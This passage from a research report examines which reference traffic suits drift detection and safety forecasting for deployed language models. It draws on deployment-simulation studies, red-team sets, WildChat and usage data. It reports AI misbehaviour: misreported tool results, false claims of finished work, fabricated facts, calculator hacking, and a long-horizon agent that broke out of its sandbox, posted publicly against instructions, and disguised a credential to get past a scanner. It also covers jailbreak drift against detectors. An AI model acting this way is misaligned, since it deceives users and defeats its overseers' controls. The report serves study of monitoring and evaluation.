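Resemblance to a red-team set is also a poor filter. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to tell attacks from ordinary prompts in 18 public datasets. The classifier using Llama-3.1-8B ranked a random attack above a random ordinary prompt with probability 0.996 when it had trained on other prompts from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets that were not in its training data. Across four models, this probability fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

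The datasets have recognisable formats, and another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Six datasets contained only attacks and five only ordinary prompts, so a classifier could often tell the two apart by recognising the dataset. Fomin also found large gaps in several datasets that contained both. If a red-team set is full of long role-playing prompts, more novelists using the system could therefore move traffic towards it even if attacks did not increase.

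### Attackers respond to the defence

Attackers choose their prompts according to what works, so A depends on the defence, whereas ordinary users change their habits mostly for reasons unrelated to the detector. Once a developer has trained the model to resist the prompts in a red-team set, attackers have less reason to use them, so those prompts may become rare while attackers move to prompts that the set doesn't contain. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains the model and its filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, so the attacks worth trying could change daily.

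Attacks drift even when attackers aren't deliberately trying to evade a detector. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary chats from 2023. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels kept misses to 0.3%, but this fails on entirely new attacks. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector, so their figures probably understate the problem.

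Attackers who adapt to avoid detection can become less effective. When Liu and colleagues chose attack queries to resemble ordinary ones, detection fell from 84% to 70% in windows with 5% attackers, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. This trade-off is less reassuring for jailbreaks, because a single dangerous answer may be all the attacker needs, whereas copying a model takes thousands of useful answers.

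### The missing record of real attacks

Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic. Without one, nobody outside the AI companies can easily check whether public attack benchmarks are close to real attacks. Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Companies have reasons not to publish their labelled attack traffic. According to *Inference-Layer Security*, doing so would reveal how many attacks got through, create legal exposure and show attackers which patterns the detectors catch. Collecting the traffic is also laborious. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a company must search 10 million requests to find 1,000 examples.

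Piet and colleagues could not use companies' traffic for privacy reasons, so they combined 3,900 jailbreaks from public sources with 19,650 ordinary requests from WildChat. They sampled some of the jailbreaks in proportion to the user votes each had received on a jailbreak-sharing website. About one prompt in six in the combined dataset is a jailbreak, but that ratio results from how they assembled the dataset and can't be used to estimate ρ in real traffic.

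### A campaign is one trial

When an expert sends a model 100 prompts and adjusts each in light of the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the formula for a clean run requires independent tests. To get a second trial, the developer must start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over. By that formula, a single campaign that finds no failure rules out as little as a single passed test.

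One campaign can still be strong evidence if it distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so an unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If dangerous models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equal evidence. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful campaign would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

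A developer can estimate the first of these percentages by running the campaign on models known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The percentage for acceptable models is harder to estimate.

A permutation test for drift treats each logged prompt as an independent observation, but prompts from the same attacker are related. On a product with little traffic, one persistent attacker can therefore look like a change among many users. Counting accounts or campaigns instead of prompts reduces this error, although an attacker may control several accounts.

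### Selected prompts as forecasts

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts resemble a red-team set because the company selected prompts that had produced failures in the past, although the users who wrote them were not necessarily attacking the model. OpenAI uses the results in system cards and launch decisions.

Williams and colleagues checked whether red-team prompts predict which kinds of misbehaviour will become more or less common when a new model replaces an old one. They compared these predictions with forecasts made by replaying a sample of recent conversations from plain traffic through the new model. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases.

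| Changes in the rate after release | Direction right, selected prompts | Direction right, plain traffic |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| All | 16 of 27 (59%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |

The gap between 54% and 92% rests on few cases. The two methods differed in five of the 13 cases, and plain traffic did better in all five, but three of those concern extremism and the other two violent wrongdoing. Without the extremism cases, plain traffic scores 9 of 10 and the other method 7 of 10.

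The evidence on predicting the rates themselves is also weak. For GPT-5.4, plain traffic gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories, with a one-sided p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues found an error in the selected-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Correcting it improved those forecasts and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. They warn against treating the final result as confirmatory.

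A set of old failures can give a misleading forecast, as it did for non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of the selected prompts in this category and GPT-5.4 to none, but in production the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. The forecast from selected prompts was 0.7, while the forecast from plain traffic was 12.0. The first forecast may have been too low because OpenAI had fixed the failures it knew about while others remained. For harassment, the forecast from selected prompts was closer to the actual rate of 63.4, at 47.6 compared with 36.5 from plain traffic.

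For rare, severe failures, which a sample of plain traffic will probably miss, OpenAI continues to rely on adversarial tests.

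## Can traffic from early deployment stand in for future use?

Unlike the other three candidates, traffic from the first weeks after release contains real users' requests in their actual proportions. A detector that uses this traffic as its reference will therefore not raise an alarm on the first day merely because tests differ from real use. A later alarm is evidence that users have changed what they send.

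Early traffic is weaker as a reference because nobody has checked most of the model's replies. It shows what was usual, but until someone measures the model's behaviour on it, that may include a good deal of harm.

### Usual traffic is not safe traffic

Williams and colleagues graded ChatGPT conversations from the second and third weeks after the release of GPT-5.4. Out of every 100,000 replies, 322 presented as fact something the model's reasoning had marked as untrue, 259 claimed that unfinished work was complete, and 207 misstated or invented tool results. If a drift detector used those two weeks as its reference and usage never changed, any alarm it raised would be false, even though about one reply in 480 would still misreport tool results.

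Behavior can also get worse without any drift if the developer replaces the model. Under GPT-5.2, the rate of misreported tool results was 65 per 100,000. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from that period through GPT-5.4, the rate was 198, close to the 207 they later measured in use. Because nearly all of the increase appeared on the old prompts, the new model probably caused it, and a detector that compared prompts could not have found it.

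In the weighted sum of P(x) · F(x), early traffic supplies the frequencies, P. To estimate the failure rates, F, the developer has to grade a sample of replies from that traffic, which makes it the evaluated distribution as well as the reference. If the mix of prompts later changes, the bound on the overall failure rate rises by at most the largest factor by which any class's share has grown. For example, 200,000 independent graded replies without a failure would support an upper bound of 1.5 failures per 100,000 replies. If no class of prompt more than doubled its share, the bound would rise to at most 3 per 100,000.

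Grades from real conversations also avoid some artefacts of testing. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations.

But the grades apply to one version of the model. After an update, the developer can wait and grade new traffic, but by then users will have already encountered any new failures. Alternatively, it can run the new model on the old conversations before release.

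### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI calls the second option deployment simulation and lists it among its current methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026). This method is the closest existing test of whether past traffic can stand in for future use. The procedure has five steps.

1. Developers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest. What remains is the opening.
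2. The new model writes the next reply to each opening, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developers' list.
4. A grader model labels each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the developers compare the two rates.

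Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The list had 20 categories, 11 for disallowed content and 9 mostly for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

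### How close the forecasts came

The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across three releases and 20 categories. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 cases per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7.

The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome, but reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. A high correlation is easy to get here because the most common behaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic was almost 150 times as frequent as the rarest, and most behaviours that are common in one model stay common in the next.

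The table shows six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
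| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast a large rise in misreported tool results and a large fall in needless confirmation. It also forecast that fabricated facts would halve and that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but both increased. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that their simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate stays the same. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, so large misses on common behaviours worsen it most. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. An earlier version of the analysis contained a transcription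 error that made the old rate of fabricated facts look much lower than it was. That error favoured the simulation, but even then its advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

The simulation came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where they changed less. Assuming no change works well when rates change little, so a developer would want the simulation for the larger changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, and an imperfect simulation can forecast a large change that never happens. The simulation did predict the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's selected prompts did, but that advantage means less if last month's rates match the simulation on the size of the error.

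### Changed traffic or an unrealistic environment

A forecast can fail because users send different things after the release, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Only the first of these counts against early traffic as a reference. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Write r(old) for its simulated rate of some behaviour on openings from GPT-5.2's period, r(new) for its simulated rate on openings from its own period, and r(use) for its actual rate in production. Then

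r(old) / r(use) = [r(old) / r(new)] × [r(new) / r(use)].

The first factor on the right compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new openings, so it isolates the effect of the change in traffic. The second compares the same model in simulation and in production on traffic from the same period, so it isolates the effect of the environment. These effects can be opposite and partly cancel.

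Changes in traffic caused less error than the imperfect environment did. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight.

The best evidence that past traffic can stand in for later traffic comes from a comparison of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT use. Conversation openings from December and January gave failure rates within a factor of 2.5 of those from March. Some of that difference may be chance, since the forecast rate for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000, or only two or three replies in a sample of 200,000.

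The figure is a measured change in failure rates, so it doesn't limit the scale factor. If the model handled a class of prompt well, that class could have become 50 times as common without affecting any of the 20 rates. If a later model handled the same class badly, the old openings would give a much worse forecast. The result also doesn't show how much error to expect when an alarm goes off. To learn that, a developer would need to measure the distance between the two sets of openings over many releases and see how the error grows with distance.

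Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error came from generating replies with a different technical pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to deal with because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the files have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

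To solve this, they had a second model imitate the tools. They tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. When the imitator had no special help, the judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4 then gave rates of misaligned behaviour similar to the real ones.

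OpenAI used this method again on the internal coding tasks, where GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models received the same tasks, a change in usage can't explain the difference. However, GPT-6 Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. The simulation was also less convincing this time, with the judge mistaking it for real traffic 42.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic from several models.

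### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can replay WildChat conversations in place of OpenAI's private ones. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. When WildChat was used to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, the prediction was right 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing (p = 0.0025), but a poor basis for choosing between two models.

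The modest rise in error is surprising given how old WildChat is. Its conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023 and 2024, and Seegmiller and Preum found clear drift even between periods within the collection. A detector with WildChat as its reference would almost certainly flag drift in today's ChatGPT traffic. Yet for most categories, the failure rates measured on WildChat were within a factor of three of the real rates. So in ordinary chat, prompts can drift a lot while the rate of misbehaviour stays roughly the same.

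*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to support a claim about a specific rate. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in production, even though the behavior was new with that model. This suggests that a new failure can show up on old prompts when the model's training causes it.

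WildChat is a worse substitute for work with tools. About 67% of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as closely connected with agents, including fabricated facts and misreported tool results, and found errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few extreme errors may account for most of the larger figure. It is still plausible that errors are larger in the agent-related categories, since a model has little occasion to misuse a tool in a short chat from 2023.

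A public collection also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and for these the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Replies to ordinary prompts may reflect a general tendency that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores might instead depend largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Another OpenAI model, o3, gave nearly the same ranking when used as the judge, but this does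 not rule out a bias that both judges share.

### Failures that past traffic does not contain

A replay can find only failures that some sampled opening triggers. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

In practice, the upper limit on an undetected failure's rate is higher than the sample size suggests. By the rule of three, 700,000 conversations without a given failure would limit its rate to about 0.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues could claim only a higher limit, 2.9 per 100,000, for new kinds of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. This is because they assumed that they would notice a new behaviour in their audit only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. At a rate of 2.9 per 100,000, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average in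 the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For ten behaviours, these chances add up to the 5% they permitted.

Even this limit depends on the audit catching every behaviour that appears at least ten times. The main evidence that it does is its detection of calculator hacking in a retrospective simulation of GPT-5.1, but that was a mild test because calculator hacking was fairly common. Developers could look for rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Such sampling would help only if the old conversations include something that provokes the failure.

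Traffic from early deployment may not stand in for future use if the new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, which was meant to block outside access, and then posted its results publicly on GitHub despite instructions to post them only to Slack. In another, a scanner blocked its attempt to use an access credential, so it split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while the program ran.

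OpenAI's existing evaluations missed these failures, which appeared during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session. OpenAI doesn't say whether the earlier evaluations included a simulated deployment. A simulation could have revealed such persistence if some old task contained a suitable restriction and the simulated tools reproduced the sandbox's weakness. But conversations in which users gave short tasks to models that soon gave up would contain little that resembles day-long autonomous work.

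New kinds of users cause the same difficulty. If a chatbot's early users are mostly students and office workers and a hospital then adopts it, the early traffic may contain very few clinical notes, and grades on that traffic will be little evidence of how the model handles them. A drift detector is useful here because it can find a large group of unfamiliar prompts. The developer would learn from the alarm that the grades no longer cover an important use.

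### Users respond to the model

OpenAI notes that any model release will itself shift the inputs, especially if users adapt to what the new model can do.

A model influences some of its own traffic within a conversation, since a user's second message responds to the model's first reply. The user may rephrase a request that the model refused, or type "yes, go ahead" when it asks for confirmation. GPT-5.4 asked for needless confirmation less than half as often as GPT-5.2, so such confirmations presumably became a little rarer even without any change in what users wanted.

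Users also learn across conversations which tasks are worth bringing to a model. Suppose a cautious model refuses most questions about drug doses, and users learn to ask elsewhere until such questions make up 0.5% of traffic. Its successor answers them, and the share rises to 2%. If the successor gives a dangerous answer to one dose question in 1,000, replaying the old traffic would predict 0.5 dangerous answers per 100,000 prompts, but the rate in use would be 2. The old model's refusals made dose questions rare in the reference traffic, even though a more willing successor especially needs testing on them.

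Deployment simulation holds the users' messages fixed, so it can't reproduce such reactions. In a long conversation, the new model receives a history in which its predecessor wrote all the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found that this didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts.

The error factor of 2.5 for changed traffic includes some adaptation, because the new openings came from one to three weeks after GPT-5.4's release. Slower changes would not yet have appeared. The comparison also mixes the effect of the model with everything else that differed between midwinter and March, such as holidays, news and school terms.

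A developer could separate these causes by giving the old and new models to randomly chosen groups of users during the same weeks. Holidays and news would affect both groups equally, so a lasting difference in what they send would be due to the model. Comparing only the first message of each conversation would then exclude reactions to earlier replies in that conversation, leaving changes in what users choose to bring to the model. An ordinary drift detector makes neither comparison, so an alarm it raises a month after a release may be due to the release itself.

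## Which stretch of traffic should be kept as the reference, and whose?

A developer who takes the reference from its own logs has to choose the dates. A fixed reference is a sample from one period, such as the launch week, that the developer keeps unchanged. A rolling reference is a recent sample that the developer keeps replacing with newer traffic. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, also describe growing references, which include all traffic from a fixed date onward.

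### A use that grows by 5% a week

Suppose questions about drug doses make up 1% of traffic in the launch week, and their share grows by 5% each week. The detector raises an alarm when the share differs from the reference by at least one percentage point.

A detector that compares each week with the week before raises no alarm in the first year, but one that compares each week with the launch week raises an alarm in week 15. The share rises by 0.05 points in the first week and by 0.6 points in the 52nd, when it reaches 12.6%. The table adds three other choices of reference and assumes equal traffic every week.

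| Reference | First alarm | Share at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Launch week | Week 15 | 2.1% |
| The week 13 weeks earlier | Week 16 | 2.2% |
| All weeks since launch | Week 20 | 2.7% |
| The week 4 weeks earlier | Week 36 | 5.8% |
| Previous week | Week 63 | 21.6% |

If the developer's tests matched the launch-week mix, the scale factor after a year is 12.6, so 3,000 clean tests support a bound of about 1.3% instead of 0.10%. A developer who relied on the weekly comparison would still quote 0.10%.

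Changing the threshold doesn't fix the weekly comparison. An alarm that required the share to double would never sound, because each week's share is 1.05 times the last. A threshold low enough to catch the early growth would produce constant false alarms, because in samples of 1,000 prompts with a true share of 1%, chance typically moves the difference between two weeks by about 0.4 percentage points.

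Looking further back helps in this example, but slower growth can still go undetected. If a use gains 0.05 points every week, its difference from the launch week reaches the threshold after 20 weeks. Against a reference that is always 13 weeks old, the difference stays at 0.65 points, below the threshold, however long the growth continues.

Real usage can change at a similar pace. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. If the share spent fixing code fell steadily, it fell by only about half a percentage point a week.

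Small changes are hard to detect even with a lot of data. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, planted changes in a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and compared successive stretches of it with a fixed reference. When the changes were large, their best detector caught 80.4% of the affected stretches and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. When the changes altered only 0.29% to 0.57% of rows, neither of the two best detectors worked reliably. They used a moving reference only on smaller artificial datasets, so the study doesn't show which kind of reference works better on the same data.

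### The case for recent traffic

A fixed reference can make a detector useless after the first real change. In the example, the alarm comes on in week 15 and stays on, so the developer would see no new alarm if a second, unrelated use began to grow in week 30. With a rolling reference, the alarm turns off once the new pattern has become usual, so it can come on again at the next sudden change.

Seasonal changes in use can also trigger alarms. If a developer releases a model in August and keeps that month as the reference, homework questions will probably trigger an alarm every September. Evidently AI's *How to choose a reference dataset in ML monitoring*, a course from a monitoring software vendor, recommends a reference that covers known cycles, or several references at once. A developer could compare this September with both last month and last September. For a chatbot, though, last September's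 users were probably talking to an older model, and many of this year's users had not yet joined.

The course also describes "static" references that an engineer updates once a month, so they are fixed only between updates. In the drug-dose example, a reference renewed every four weeks would first raise an alarm in week 36, the same week as a rolling reference four weeks old.

The length of the window is a separate choice. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid ones. A sample from a long window also averages over everything that happened in it. Hinder and colleagues warn that this can hide drift when windows are badly chosen, although they cite theoretical work suggesting that this is seldom a problem in practice.

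With either kind of reference, the false-alarm rate is hard to interpret when the detector runs repeatedly. Pullu and colleagues point out that successive tests are related, either because their windows overlap or because they share one fixed reference. If the launch-week sample happens to contain unusually few health questions, every later comparison repeats that error. A daily test at the 0.05 level should produce about 18 false alarms a year, but they may therefore come in one long run.

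Recent traffic may also give better forecasts of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues based their deployment simulations on old conversations from long windows, which offer broad coverage and some protection against seasonal effects. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. Their GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 traffic they wanted to predict began on 12 March.

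They changed their minds after comparing weekly misbehaviour rates under GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. At the median across categories, rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Above the 75th percentile, rates varied more between releases, so the largest changes came with new models.

This is weak evidence that users changed what they sent. Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI also updated the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and made other adjustments during each release, any of which could change behaviour on identical prompts. Chance probably contributes too. Their GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, about 14,000 a week. At GPT-5's rate of 5.6 unsafe self-harm answers per 100,000 replies, a typical week would contain one case or none. If the weekly rates come from that sample, we should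 expect large swings in the rarer categories.

Forecasting and slow-drift detection therefore need reference traffic from different dates. Last week's traffic may be the best guide to next week's, but it is the worst reference in the table for detecting slow growth. A developer can keep both last week's traffic and a sample from launch, using the launch sample to track how far usage has moved since the safety tests.

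### Products and users missing from the sample

Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and traffic through the API, which lets other companies' programs call the model. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with a file attachment. They describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

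A reference with these gaps can't support a claim about the failure rate across all of OpenAI's products. If the missing products carry a share e of traffic, and the failure rate on the rest is f, then

(1 − e) · f ≤ overall failure rate ≤ (1 − e) · f + e.

If 10% of traffic is missing and the rest fails 0.01% of the time, the overall failure rate could be anything from 0.009% to just over 10%. A rate near the top of that range is very unlikely, but the reference doesn't rule it out.

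The gaps also undermine other kinds of claim. The sample has no attachments, so it can't support a claim that the developer's tests covered the ways people use uploaded contracts or medical records. It has no Codex traffic, so it provides little evidence about whether trained behaviour carries over to agents. It is also a poor basis for judging attacks, because someone planning misuse has a reason to choose a temporary chat or refuse permission to use the data.

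*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Enterprise's text output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. In firms that had adopted it by June 2025, output rose nearly fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth. If Enterprise grows faster than the consumer product, their combined traffic shifts towards office work even if users of both products keep doing the same tasks. Keeping a separate reference for each product avoids mistaking that shift for a change in people's habits.

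OpenAI's own staff would be a poor substitute for the missing Codex customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that during one week in June 2026, about 67% of Codex users with business accounts never ran two agents at the same time, compared with 11% of OpenAI workers.

Permission to use data can also change. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the reasons old traffic could become unrepresentative. If many cautious users withdrew permission in one month, the logged sample would drift even if actual use stayed the same.

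### New users or new habits

A change in traffic may mean that existing users have changed their habits or that different people have arrived. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) separated the two using conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They followed 11,905 users, sampled to represent both light and heavy users well, and drew a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to represent the population. They excluded anyone who had used the product in the previous three months, so as to observe people near their first conversation. GPT-4o-mini labelled the purpose and subject of each conversation.

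Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the population-level changes were about three times the size of the changes within individual users, and that the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times the size of those within-user changes. Among the lightest users, those who joined later already behaved differently from those who joined earlier, so new users drove most of the trend.

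The population sample also excluded people who had used Copilot before April. Since individual habits were stable, the mix across the whole product probably changed less than these figures suggest.

New users alone can cause drift. Suppose 2% of established users' prompts and 8% of newcomers' prompts concern medication. If newcomers grow from 10% to 40% of traffic, the overall share rises from 2.6% to 4.4% without anyone changing their habits. A bound on the failure rate weakens just as it would if everyone had started asking more about medication. To see that newcomers caused the rise, and so whose conversations to grade first, the developer needs a reference divided by how long each account has been active. Habits were stable in the Copilot data, which suggests that the newcomers won't soon behave like established users.

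Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025, but they had to treat each IP address as a user, which makes the results for individuals less reliable. They also found that much of the data didn't come from ordinary conversation. They called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. Conversations from 774 such templates made up 39% of the dataset. The most common template, for a chatbot character in a group on the gaming platform Blockman Go, appeared 200,698 times.

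Most of the top templates appeared in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only earlier data for their main results. Seegmiller and Preum's WildChat sample ends in May 2024, so it also avoids the bursts. If a detector's reference included the later months, it could raise an alarm just because somebody had switched off a program that sent templated prompts. Counting each template once would prevent that, but it would be the wrong way to measure the failure rate per reply, because the model answers every templated prompt.

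Even the earlier WildChat data differs from ordinary use. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. WildChat users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, so an outsider who adopts WildChat as a reference is comparing today's traffic with that of unusually keen early users.

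### Prompts, conversations and agent runs

The developer must also decide what counts as one item in the reference, such as a prompt, a conversation, or an agent run (everything an agent does between receiving a request and stopping). Williams and colleagues sampled individual user messages, so a conversation with 50 messages was 50 times as likely to supply an item as a conversation with one. That method suits measuring the failure rate per reply, but measuring the rate per conversation would need a different sample.

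The choice between sampling by user and weighting by output matters most for agents. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the four weeks to 11 June 2026, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the text generated for individual users across Codex and ChatGPT. A sample of users would barely include agents, whereas a sample weighted by output would include a lot of their work.

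A detector that compares only prompts can miss drift when agent runs get longer. A user may type "fix the failing tests" in January and again in June, but the agent may take ten actions the first time and 100 the second. If each action independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of harm per prompt rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, prompts led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100.

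Averages can hide longer runs as well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts. The median stayed around 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A random sample of 1,000 turns would contain about one that long, so a developer would have to count very long turns separately. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base and the return from holiday projects to ordinary work may explain the decline.

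Sometimes the change is visible in the prompts. Johnston and colleagues had a model read Codex prompts and estimate how long each task would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one task of more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Part of that rise could come from people sending more prompts, since each one is another chance to include a long task. A detector that groups prompts only by topic could still miss the change.

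For agents, the reference should therefore record the whole run, including its length, the tools the agent used and the order of its actions. OpenAI similarly recommends that safety evaluations match the distribution and length of real runs, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. Each run should count as one observation in the drift test, as an attacker's campaign should.

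A developer can build such a reference only where it can see whole runs. Anthropic can follow complete sessions in Claude Code but has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. It therefore analysed individual tool calls for API traffic, and a sample of those overrepresents agents that make many calls. The customers who build the agents would have to provide evidence about whole runs on the API.

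## Which reference suits which safety claim?

The same change in usage can look very different against each of the four references. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's developer sorts prompts into five classes and calculates each class's share of the first month's traffic, a safety evaluation set of 5,000 prompts, a red-team set and the post-training data.

| Class | Launch traffic | Evaluation set | Red-team set | Post-training data |
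|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60% | 20% | 0% | 45% |
| Coding | 30% | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Health | 8% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Misuse | 0.1% | 28% | 80% | 5% |
| Agent tasks | 1.9% | 2% | 0% | 5% |

The model gave no harmful answers to the 5,000 test prompts. If the prompts had matched real use, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/5,000, or 0.06%. But everyday questions make up 60% of use and only 20% of the test prompts, so the scale factor is 3 and the bound at launch is 0.18%. This bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use within each class, and that the judge recognises every failure.

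### Agent tasks grow

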